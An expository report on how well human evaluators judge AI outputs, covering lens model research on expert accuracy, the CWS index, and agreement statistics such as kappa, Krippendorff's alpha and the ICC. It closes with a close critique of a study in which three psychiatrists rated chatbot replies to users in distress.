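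*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) excluded studies in which judges received feedback during the task, because professionals often get little feedback in their daily work. In the remaining 31 studies, average accuracy was 0.39, or 0.45 after corrections for measurement error and similar problems. Psychology had the lowest figure, at 0.22. The experts in the psychology studies were consistent (0.85) and their tasks were predictable (0.80), but the weights they gave to the evidence matched the true weights poorly (0.17). There were only four such tasks, so the exact number means little, but the result does show that experts can fail in a predictable environment if they have never learned what predicts the outcome.

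What might help depends on which factor is low. Averaging several ratings, or applying a fixed formula to what the evaluators observe, makes up for inconsistency. Training can improve a poor match. If the available cues don't predict the outcome, none of these will help much, and the auditor needs different information or a different question.

The type of training matters too. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people learned better when they saw the outcome of each case, but information about how the cues related to the outcome did help. This seems to conflict with Kahneman and Klein's emphasis on feedback, but the learning experiments lasted only about 100 trials on average, whereas a nurse or a firefighter learns over years. An evaluator hired to look at a few hundred AI outputs is much more like the participants in those experiments, and would probably gain more from a briefing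 on the system's known weaknesses than from being told whether each judgement was right.

The same data support keeping people involved even when a formula weighs the cues. In tasks with more than three cues, judges' average accuracy was 0.62 when they had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter gave them the cues as numbers. The tasks differed in other ways, but experts may well be better at finding or assessing cues than at combining them.

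### Confidence and seniority

Auditors often have little to go on when they choose evaluators except a CV and an air of certainty. Both are weak guides.

*Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when people say they are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are an exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make the same kind of forecast every day and find out the next day whether they were right.

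Kahneman learned about unfounded confidence as a young man assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he got to know each candidate and could predict how they would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, regardless of its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make people very sure of themselves. An evaluator who reads ten fluent chatbot replies to ten similar questions risks becoming overconfident in the same way, because the later replies strengthen the impression while adding little new evidence.

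Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were no more accurate than novices. After allowing for differences between the tasks, experts were more consistent, but not by enough to improve their overall accuracy. In the studies that Kaufmann and colleagues analysed, average accuracy was 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students. Only one of those studies tested both groups on the same tasks, and experts may have had harder ones, so the result doesn't mean that an auditor should prefer students. But it's hard to reconcile with the idea that years in a profession guarantee better judgement. Larrick and Feiler note that people stop improving when their cases no longer challenge them, so twenty years of routine work may teach little more than five.

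### Testing evaluators without an answer key

The direct way to find out whether evaluators are accurate is to give them cases with known answers. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out the difficulty, which is that fields where experts work seldom have such a standard, and that this is why anyone needs the experts in the first place. The *Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index*, or CWS, is an attempt to get around the problem. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argued that any expert must be able to do two things without which accuracy is impossible, namely tell different cases apart and treat similar cases alike. The index divides a measure of the first ability by a measure of inconsistency:

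CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose three evaluators rate the danger of three chatbot replies from 0 to 100, then rate the same replies again some weeks later, when they have forgotten their first scores. In a simple version of the index, an evaluator's discrimination is the variance between their average scores for the three replies, and their inconsistency is the average variance between their two scores for the same reply.

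| | Mild reply | Middling reply | Dangerous reply | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 18, 22 | 48, 52 | 78, 82 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |
| Ben | 30, 50 | 40, 60 | 50, 70 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Carl | 82, 78 | 52, 48 | 22, 18 | 900 | 8 | 112.5 |

Ben's scores are close to useless, because two of his ratings of the same reply differ by more than the average ratings of neighbouring replies do. The index detects this without anyone knowing which reply is dangerous. But Carl, whose ratings are all backwards, gets the same excellent result as Anna. An evaluator who scored the replies purely by length would do even better, because the inconsistency would be zero. Larrick and Feiler make a similar point about an astrologer, who can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything.

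A good CWS score is therefore necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. A bad score should also be interpreted carefully, because if the replies in the sample are equally dangerous, an accurate evaluator will rate them the same.

The evidence on how well the CWS index identifies experts is mixed. In realistic simulations of air traffic control, high scores went with fewer cases of aircraft getting too close together. *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, by Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, compared how qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in weather-related flying scenarios. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. Either flying teaches people less about judging weather risk than one would hope, or the index can't detect what they learn. An auditor could still use CWS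 to screen out evaluators like Ben, then check the rest against whatever known answers exist.

### Predicting where an AI will fail

In an audit, evaluators examine a sample of an AI system's outputs and must judge what it implies about the other cases. For this task, the AI system is the environment whose regularities they must learn.

People can predict some of the errors an AI makes with images. Müller cites two studies in which they could often predict when and how an AI would misclassify a picture, and others that describe puzzling errors people did not expect.

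The findings of Vafa and colleagues and of Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that language models are harder to predict, although Vafa and colleagues' 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. In lens model terms, G is low because evaluators give too much weight to the cue "how hard would I find this?". The cue works well for predicting other people, and everyone has had a lifetime of feedback on it, so it is probably hard to give up.

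Evaluators could learn better cues if they got the right feedback. Someone who checks a detector's highlights against a list of the people present immediately learns of every error. But a physician who reviews an AI's diagnoses may never learn of the errors, because patients fail to return, other doctors take over, or the diagnosis remains uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues note these same obstacles in medical practice in general.

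Feedback can also be one-sided. Larrick and Feiler describe managers who see how the people they hired perform but never how the rejected candidates would have done. Similarly, an audit panel that blocks an AI system won't find out whether the system would have been safe. If the panel approves a system that fails once in a million uses, it may see no failures for a long time and conclude that its judgement was sound.

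Even well-learned knowledge of cues can become outdated when the developer releases a new version. Suppose a detector's errors depend on two unrelated cues, how dark the scene is and how crowded it is, and darkness matters four times as much. An evaluator who has learned these weights has a G of 1. An update then makes the detector much better in the dark but worse in crowds, which reverses the weights. If the evaluator keeps using the old weights, G drops to (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (4² + 1²) = 8/17, or about 0.47, and the accuracy of the evaluator's predictions falls by more than half.

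The evaluator would have no sign of this problem, because the errors are as predictable as before, the CWS score would not change, and the evaluator is just as consistent and experienced, and presumably just as confident. Detecting it would require new cases with known answers, taken from the new version.

A formula would not solve the problem of changing conditions, because Kahneman and Klein list a low risk of such change among the requirements for using one. Sharing knowledge may help more. Larrick and Feiler compare individual learning with medicine, where students start from thousands of past studies and don't have to discover every treatment by trial and error. A shared record of where each version of an AI system failed could give evaluators experience that none of them could gather alone. The record would need constant updating, because shared knowledge can also preserve mistakes,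 as it did when doctors passed on bloodletting for centuries.

Some cues are more likely than others to stay useful after a model is updated. People lying down are hard for a detector to recognise partly because of the images themselves, so this cue may hold for several versions. A chatbot's tendency to get worse after a certain phrase is specific to one model, and an auditor shouldn't count on it after an update.

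### Suicide risk

Clinicians predict suicide risk barely better than chance, according to the meta-analysis that Jafari and colleagues cite. They are dedicated and highly trained, but they have never had a predictable environment to learn from. Formulas do better than clinicians but may still predict poorly.

The rarity of suicide is a large part of the problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and a clinician far better than any real one flags 8 of those 10 and wrongly flags only a tenth of the others. The clinician has then given 8 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged patients will die by suicide.

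The clinician cannot tell from experience how good the warnings were. Almost all flagged patients survive, and some may have survived because the warning led to treatment. Outcomes are a poor guide to a prediction's accuracy when the doctor's own actions affect them. The typhoid doctor's actions made his predictions come true, and a good clinician can make a correct warning look false by treating the patient.

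Jafari and colleagues point out that clinicians normally draw on body language, posture and a long history with the patient, none of which is available to a psychiatrist who rates the potential harm of a chatbot's reply from an isolated piece of text. The same reply may help one user and harm another, depending on things the psychiatrist can't see, so even a skilled evaluator will find the outcome hard to predict from the reply alone. In their study, the researchers wrote the users' messages themselves, so no patient's later condition could confirm or refute a rating. With more practice, psychiatrists would become faster and perhaps more consistent, but they would not learn when they were wrong.

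Psychiatrists may still be skilled at judging how a patient will respond in the short term. Kahneman and Klein think that psychotherapists can get ample feedback on short-term judgements, but go wrong when they carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones. A psychiatrist sees within minutes whether a question made a patient open up or fall silent. It seems reasonable to ask psychiatrists whether a reply overlooked a plain statement of intent, or whether it would probably end the conversation. A score for "potential for harm" also requires a longer-term forecast. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study all had the relevant training, and they disagreed most about the replies on suicide and self-harm.

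## How is agreement between evaluators measured, and when does the figure mislead?

An auditor without an answer key can still check whether evaluators agree with each other. Several statistics measure this agreement, and the same ratings can score very high on one and very low on another. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, an overview by Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), matches the statistics to the type of rating.

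| Statistic | Suitable ratings | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, two evaluators | Matching verdicts with all verdicts |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two evaluators | Agreement with the agreement expected by chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale, two or more evaluators | Disagreement about the same output with disagreement between shuffled scores |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Mostly numerical scores, ideally three or more evaluators | Differences between outputs with all differences in the scores |

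### Agreement by chance

Percent agreement is easy to understand, but evaluators will sometimes agree by luck. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two tossed coins, which show the same side about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both evaluators kept their totals for each verdict but gave the verdicts out at random. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

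Suppose two evaluators judge 100 chatbot replies. They agree that 90 are safe, and each flags a different five as unsafe. Their agreement is 90%. Since each calls 95% of the replies safe, they would agree by chance on "safe" 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and on "unsafe" 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or 90.5% in total. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the *kappa paradox*. Kowalska and colleagues illustrate it with two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was good enough for the dog to be bred. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of those 53 were passes. When the researchers changed the data so that the specialists agreed on 27 passes and 26 fails, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

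The paradox makes it risky to compare kappas between AI systems. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked answers from five language models as correct or incorrect. On average, two physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model (0.618) than for the large one (0.656).

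Some researchers instead use a statistic that depends less on how common each verdict is. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is 2pₒ − 1, which comes to 0.80 for the chatbot replies. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently and comes to 0.89. Both are much higher than −0.05, but they are worse guides for a safety audit because the two evaluators never agreed that a reply was dangerous.

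The results for the dogs' right eyes also suggest that a low kappa can reflect real disagreement. The specialists passed right eyes about as often as left eyes, yet kappa for the right eyes was 0.91. Both specialists failed six of the seven right eyes that at least one of them failed, but only one of the eight such left eyes.

Agreement is clearer when reported separately for each verdict. Agreement on "unsafe" is 2*d* / (2*d* + *m*), where *d* is the number of outputs that both evaluators flagged and *m* is the number that only one of them flagged. In the chatbot example, agreement is 95% for "safe" and 0% for "unsafe". For the left eyes, it was 94% for passes and 22% for fails.

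None of these figures is precise when one verdict is very rare. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the left-eye kappa ran from −0.02 to 0.38. An auditor who wants to know whether evaluators agree about dangerous outputs needs enough such outputs in the sample.

### The same ranking with different scores

For scores on a scale, exact matches matter less than the size of the differences. Krippendorff's alpha is:

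alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same output, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set. For numerical scores, analysts usually square the differences, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains that alpha can be calculated even when some ratings are missing, provided that at least two evaluators have scored each output. This is useful when no evaluator has time to score everything.

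The ICC is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs. It has two main versions, which differ in how they treat *rater severity*, an evaluator's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than others:

- consistency ICC = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(residual)]
- absolute-agreement ICC = V(outputs) / [V(outputs) + V(severity) + V(residual)]

V stands for variance, and the residual is whatever neither the output nor the evaluator's severity explains.

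Suppose Dana scores three replies 40, 50 and 60 for safety, and Emil scores the same replies 60, 70 and 80. They rank the replies identically, but Emil is 20 points more generous. The variance is 100 for the replies, 200 for evaluator severity and 0 for the residual. The consistency ICC is 1 because it leaves out severity, while the absolute-agreement ICC includes it and is 100/300, or 0.33. Alpha is 0 because the average squared difference between their scores for the same reply is 400, the same as the average across all pairs of the six scores.

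The figure that matters depends on how the auditor will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that consistency is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated items, but comparing scores with a preset mark requires absolute agreement. If the pass mark is 65, Dana fails all three replies and Emil passes two.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams with and without AI, used four raters whose average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Alpha was close to zero, but the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Every rater scored every submission, so differences in severity cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. The low alpha therefore did not undermine that comparison, but it would have been a serious problem if they had wanted to know whether any single proposal was good enough.

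*Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both versions of the ICC. If the consistency version is clearly larger, the evaluators differ systematically. Geijer and colleagues add that a published ICC cannot be understood unless the researchers report which version they used, whether the same evaluators scored everything, whether those evaluators represent a wider population, and whether the figure describes one evaluator or the average of several.

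### When the outputs hardly differ

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) depends on how much the outputs vary in quality as well as on how accurate the evaluators are. Suppose evaluators score outputs on a five-point scale with an error variance of 0.25, which means they are typically half a point off. If the quality of the outputs has a variance of 1.0, the ICC is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.80. The developer then improves the system until nearly all of its outputs are good, and their variance falls to 0.05. The ICC drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 0.17, even though the evaluators are as accurate as before.

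*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines reliability as the ability to distinguish between the things measured, and agreement as the degree to which the scores are identical. By these definitions, the evaluators of the improved system agree as closely as before but have poor reliability. Their ICC of 0.17 shows that their individual scores are of little use for ranking the outputs, but it is no reason to doubt their finding that the outputs are good.

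The same arithmetic makes it easy to inflate an ICC. If an auditor replaces one in twenty of these uniformly good outputs with one that is three points worse, the variance between outputs rises to about 0.48 and the ICC to about 0.66, even though the evaluators are no better at judging. Reporting the typical error in scale points next to the ICC prevents this confusion, because that error is half a point in all three cases.

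### How many evaluators are enough?

Averaging the scores of several evaluators leaves the differences between outputs intact and reduces independent error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the ICC of an average of *k* evaluators:

ICC of the average = *k* × ICC / [1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC]

It can be rearranged to show how many evaluators are necessary to reach a target:

*k* = target × (1 − ICC) / [ICC × (1 − target)]

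The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies for Jafari and colleagues had a single-rater ICC of about 0.27 overall. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts an ICC of about 0.525 for the average of their ratings, which matches the reported figure. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 psychiatrists (0.80 × 0.73 / (0.27 × 0.20) = 10.8). The lowest single-rater ICC for any criterion was 0.087, and an average rating that reached 0.80 on that criterion would take about 42 psychiatrists.

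Few audits have the budget for 42 psychiatrists, and hiring them would probably not be worthwhile. The formula treats disagreement as random error around one correct score, which is wrong if the psychiatrists disagree about what makes a good reply.

### Errors that evaluators share

More evaluators also help less than the formula suggests when their errors are correlated. Let each evaluator's error have a variance of σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. The sum of *k* errors then has a variance of *k*σ², plus ρσ² for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average error:

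σ²[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] / *k*

As *k* grows, the variance of the panel's mean error approaches ρσ² but never falls below it. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.53 for three evaluators, 0.37 for ten and 0.32 for 42. If the errors were independent, the variance for 42 evaluators would be 0.02. At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited panel is no more precise than 3.3 independent evaluators.

Finding evaluators who make different mistakes can therefore be more useful than finding more evaluators. Averaging the judgements of ten evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.1 gives an error variance of 0.19, which is much lower than the variance for 42 evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.3.

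Shared errors have many sources. Müller's volunteers, for instance, let danger influence their ratings of detection. The ten physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study worked independently, but all saw the same reference answer next to each question. This probably helped them, but a wrong reference answer could have misled them all.

Shared errors can also increase measured agreement. Suppose the true quality of outputs has a variance of 0.5, and each evaluator's errors also have a variance of 0.5 and are unrelated to quality. If the errors are independent between evaluators, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.50. If they correlate at 0.6, the evaluators share an error variance of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which the ICC formula counts as real differences between outputs. The ICC rises to (0.5 + 0.3) / 1.0 = 0.80, although each evaluator is as inaccurate as before.

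The average of a very large panel would correlate almost perfectly with true quality in the case with independent errors, but only at √(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.79 in the case with shared errors. The panel with the higher ICC is therefore less accurate, which the auditor can discover only by checking some outputs against a criterion.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

A single agreement figure doesn't show why evaluators disagree, and the remedy depends on the reason. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise:

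- *Level noise* is variation in severity. Dana and Emil have only this kind.
- *Pattern noise* comes from evaluators' different reactions to particular cases. One may be relaxed about advice on medication but strict about anything that resembles a diagnosis, while a colleague is the reverse, and their averages may be identical.
- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might score the same reply differently when tired or after reading a much worse one.

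The three components of noise, expressed as variances, add up to the total. *Generalizability theory* is a statistical method for estimating such components. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, contrast it with classical test theory, which puts all error into a single term. In an audit where every evaluator scores every output on several occasions, the method divides the variance into seven parts. Three are for outputs, evaluators and occasions, three are for the interactions between each pair of these, and the last combines the three-way interaction with any remaining error. Severity is the evaluator part, and stable pattern noise is the interaction between evaluators and outputs.

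The method has two stages. A *G study* (for "generalizability") uses a trial set of ratings to estimate how much each source of variation contributes. A *D study* (for "decision") uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be. Song and colleagues applied the method to 120 texts that 30 students wrote for a Chinese exam, which let them separate differences between students from differences between writing tasks and between raters.

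To see why the breakdown matters, suppose a G study finds a variance of 0.40 for outputs, 0.10 for severity, 0.30 for stable pattern noise and 0.20 for occasion noise. For simplicity, occasion noise is independent across ratings. The auditor can collect at most six ratings per output and wants absolute agreement.

| Design | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Six evaluators, once each | (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 6 = 0.10 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 |
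| Three evaluators, twice each | (0.10 + 0.30) / 3 + 0.20 / 6 = 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.57 = 0.71 |
| One evaluator, six times | 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 / 6 = 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.83 = 0.48 |

Asking one evaluator repeatedly reduces only occasion noise, so it wastes most of the effort here. If occasion noise made up nearly all of the error, the three designs would be almost equally good, and the auditor could avoid the cost of recruiting and training more people.

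Most audits collect one score per evaluator and output. The auditor then can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise, because an unusual score could reflect either the evaluator's settled opinion or their state of mind that day. If evaluators rescore even a small share of the outputs, without being told which, the auditor can estimate both. The distinction matters because occasion noise is always unwanted, whereas a stable pattern may reflect a defensible view about what the system should do.

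### Correcting for severe evaluators

Severity does the most damage when evaluators score different outputs. If a harsh evaluator happens to get most of one system's outputs, that system will look worse than it is. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which comes from educational testing, estimates each evaluator's severity and the quality of each output at the same time. For two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5, the model is:

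log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower score) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

*Quality* is a property of the output, and *severity* is a property of the evaluator. *Difficulty* is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, such as factual accuracy, and the *threshold* is how hard it is to move up that step of the scale. If the right-hand side is 2 for a lenient evaluator, and the score will be one of the two, the higher score has an 88% chance. For an evaluator two units more severe, the right-hand side is 0 and the chance is 50%.

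The model can separate an evaluator's severity from a system's quality only if the evaluators' work overlaps. If Dana scores all of one system's outputs and Emil all of another's, a low average for the first system could be due to Dana's severity or the system's poor quality. To create enough overlap, Dana and Emil can both score a moderate number of the same outputs, or a third evaluator can score some from each system.

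*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings that OpenAI published with its earlier research on text summaries. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, but also human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

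Most raters had similar severity, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters also avoided the ends of the scale, a habit called *centrality*, which makes good and bad outputs look more alike. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a version of the model that can detect centrality because it estimates separate thresholds for each rater.

The adjustment changed the ranking. By raw averages, the best model was T5, which had learned from example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. The larger of the two had received many of its scores from the severe rater who avoided the ends of the scale.

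Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept, and the adjusted ranking warrants caution. They fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because their data could not support a joint model that included the source. Quality scores from separate fits are comparable only if every fit uses the same zero point. They also had no independent measure of quality to show that the adjusted ranking was more accurate than the raw one. The study does establish that the choice between raw and adjusted scores can change which system ranks first.

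The model also assumes that severity is constant. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, criticise it for treating all raters as equally consistent and for ignoring the order in which they work. Their extension lets a rater be harsher towards some subjects than others, which is close to pattern noise. It also lets a rating depend on the quality of the previous subject, and lets the rater's ability to tell subjects apart change through tiredness or practice. These effects are plausible in a long session with chatbot replies, but estimating them all requires many ratings. A small audit may do better to shuffle the outputs differently for each evaluator, so that order effects don't always fall on the same outputs.

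### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers usually judge agreement by fixed cut-offs. Jafari and colleagues, for example, follow a common guideline under which an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is excellent. For Krippendorff's alpha, they consider data that score below 0.67 too unreliable for drawing conclusions.

Such cut-offs make it harder for researchers to present weak agreement as strong, but Kowalska and colleagues call the ones for kappa somewhat arbitrary. The left-eye kappa of 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one well-known scale and "poor" on two others. Geijer and colleagues note that no agreement figure is directly tied to clinical usefulness, so the same figure may be sufficient in one setting but not in another. High agreement also does not prove that the rating scale works. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine language models reached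 an alpha of 0.758 on a question whose answer options did not function in the intended order.

A threshold for acceptable agreement is better based on the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose replies need a score of 60 out of 100 to pass, and one reply deserves 55. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 and an ICC of 0.75, a quarter of their variance is error, so the error has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a single evaluator will pass this reply about 16% of the time. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 and the same "excellent" ICC, the standard deviation of the error is 10 points and the chance of a wrong pass is about 31%.

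Either error rate might be acceptable for choosing the friendlier of two writing styles. For advice to someone in a crisis, an auditor might tolerate a wrong pass for only one in a hundred such replies. If each evaluator has an error of 5 points, meeting that limit would require averaging the scores of six independent evaluators, which reduces the error to about 2 points and the chance of a wrong pass to 0.7%. The auditor can therefore base the size of the panel on the harm at stake, without needing a general label for the ICC.

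This calculation still leaves out the errors that evaluators share, because the ICC does not count them as errors. If the evaluators also share an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, perhaps because a confident tone impresses all of them, then even an unlimited panel would wrongly pass about one in twenty replies that deserve a 55.

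## Do clinical experts agree on whether an AI's answer is safe?

Saying that a reply deserves a 55 assumes that it has a right score. Jafari and colleagues doubt that replies to people in mental distress have one. The three psychiatrists in their study agreed poorly on how to rate such replies, and the researchers conclude that they disagreed on principle, so averaging their ratings cannot settle the disagreement. The data support this conclusion well for one of the eight things the psychiatrists rated, and much less clearly for the others.

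### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, a heavy drinker might report that his hangovers are getting worse and his wife is worried, or only hint at his drinking by saying that his evenings have become more elaborate. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered every message.

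In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists went through the scales together, practised on other examples and discussed where their scores differed. Each then rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had produced each one. They scored eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best): severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, actionability (how practical the suggested steps are) and boundaries (how clearly the reply states the AI's role and limits).

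The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. To compare topics, the researchers calculated the average distance of the three psychiatrists' scores for each reply from their mean. This deviation is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 3, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. It averaged 0.598 for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for replies about ADHD, a statistically significant but modest difference (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26 points). Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most contested topics, although replies about hallucinations had a slightly higher deviation (0.602) than either. Part of the gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD may come from the subject matter, because a poor reply about ADHD is unlikely to be fatal, which leaves less room to disagree about harm.

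### Three outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different ideas of a good reply.

Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed any reply that couldn't hurt someone, even if it did little to help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would keep talking and go on to seek help. B considered a reply a failure if it was so cold that the person would close the chat, even if its content was harmless. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances. Words that suit one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot doesn't know how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to.

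The experts disagreed most about boundaries. C gave a reply a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. As a result, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%) and averaged 2.13, while A averaged 3.82 and B 3.54.

Jafari and colleagues also stress that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. This adds little, because C also gave a 2 to about 89% of the other replies.

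### A scale read backwards

Jafari and colleagues use the harm scores to argue that C's ratings were coherent. C's averages were the highest of the three psychiatrists', at 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and the researchers take high scores to mean more harm. On this reading, C found the replies both more dangerous and less adequate than the other two did.

But in their rubric, lower scores mean more harm. A severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. Likelihood runs from near-certain at 1 to none at 5. So C saw the *least* harm, and B, who averaged 3.94 and 3.96, saw the most. The scores almost certainly follow the rubric, because the psychiatrists had its wording in front of them as they rated. If 5 had meant the worst harm, all three would have considered the average chatbot reply close to lethal. The error remains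 in the version that carries the publication details of FAccT 2026, the conference that accepted the study.

C's ratings still make sense when read correctly. One can believe that chatbots rarely do damage but too often lack warmth and fail to say what they are. This differs from the view the researchers describe, yet their interviews seemed to fit the mistaken reading well. That is a reason to be wary of explaining ratings by what raters later say about themselves.

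The averages also show that the harm scores cluster near the safe end of the scale, which lowers the ICC even when people rate carefully. We therefore can't tell from the ICCs of 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood whether the psychiatrists would have agreed about a dangerous reply. It would be more useful to know how many replies got a 1 or 2 for severity from at least one psychiatrist, and how often a colleague agreed. Anyone can count these from the ratings the researchers have released.

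### Scatter, offsets and standards

Disagreement of principle is only one possible explanation of the low agreement. Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What happens | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | A psychiatrist scores the same reply differently on another day | Slip some replies in twice |
| Constant offset | One psychiatrist scores lower throughout but ranks the replies as the others do | Subtract each psychiatrist's average for the factor and compare again |
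| Different standards | Scores diverge on replies with a particular feature, such as a missing disclaimer | Record each psychiatrist's standard beforehand and use it to predict which replies will divide them |
| Different assumptions | Each psychiatrist imagines a different user | Supply the missing facts and see whether the scores converge |

Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody can say how much random scatter there was. It could be considerable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. When the cells were atypical, a borderline category, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge the lack of repeat ratings as a limitation, but they also state that the disagreement "is not measurement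 error", which they could not know without repeat ratings.

Constant offsets contributed to the low agreement. For boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which the researchers interpret to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But an offset alone can push alpha below zero. In the earlier example of Dana and Emil, alpha was 0, and it would fall to −0.29 if Emil were 30 points more generous instead of 20. The ICC for boundaries was low but positive, and its confidence interval (0.051 to 0.123) excludes zero, so the psychiatrists agreed slightly on which replies set better boundaries.

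On this factor, the three psychiatrists' average scores have a variance of 0.82. The published counts imply a variance of about 0.5 within A's scores and at most 0.5 within C's. By this rough estimate, differences between the psychiatrists' averages account for more than half of the total variance, unless B's scores were extremely spread out.

Offsets mattered less in *HealthBench*, a collection of health conversations for testing medical AI. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements from it, in which 186 physicians decided whether replies met particular written criteria. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance. Perhaps a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion leaves less room for generosity than a five-point scale does. One unusual rater also has much more influence among three psychiatrists than among 186 physicians.

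C gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest for both kinds of harm, so a single correction for severity would make some of C's scores less comparable with the other experts' scores. Even a harsh marker would also separate better replies from worse ones, whereas C's long run of 2s looks much more like the result of a yes-or-no rule about whether the reply contains the reminder. If C applied that rule, the 28 replies that did not get a 2 should mostly be the ones with a reminder, which readers could check in the public data.

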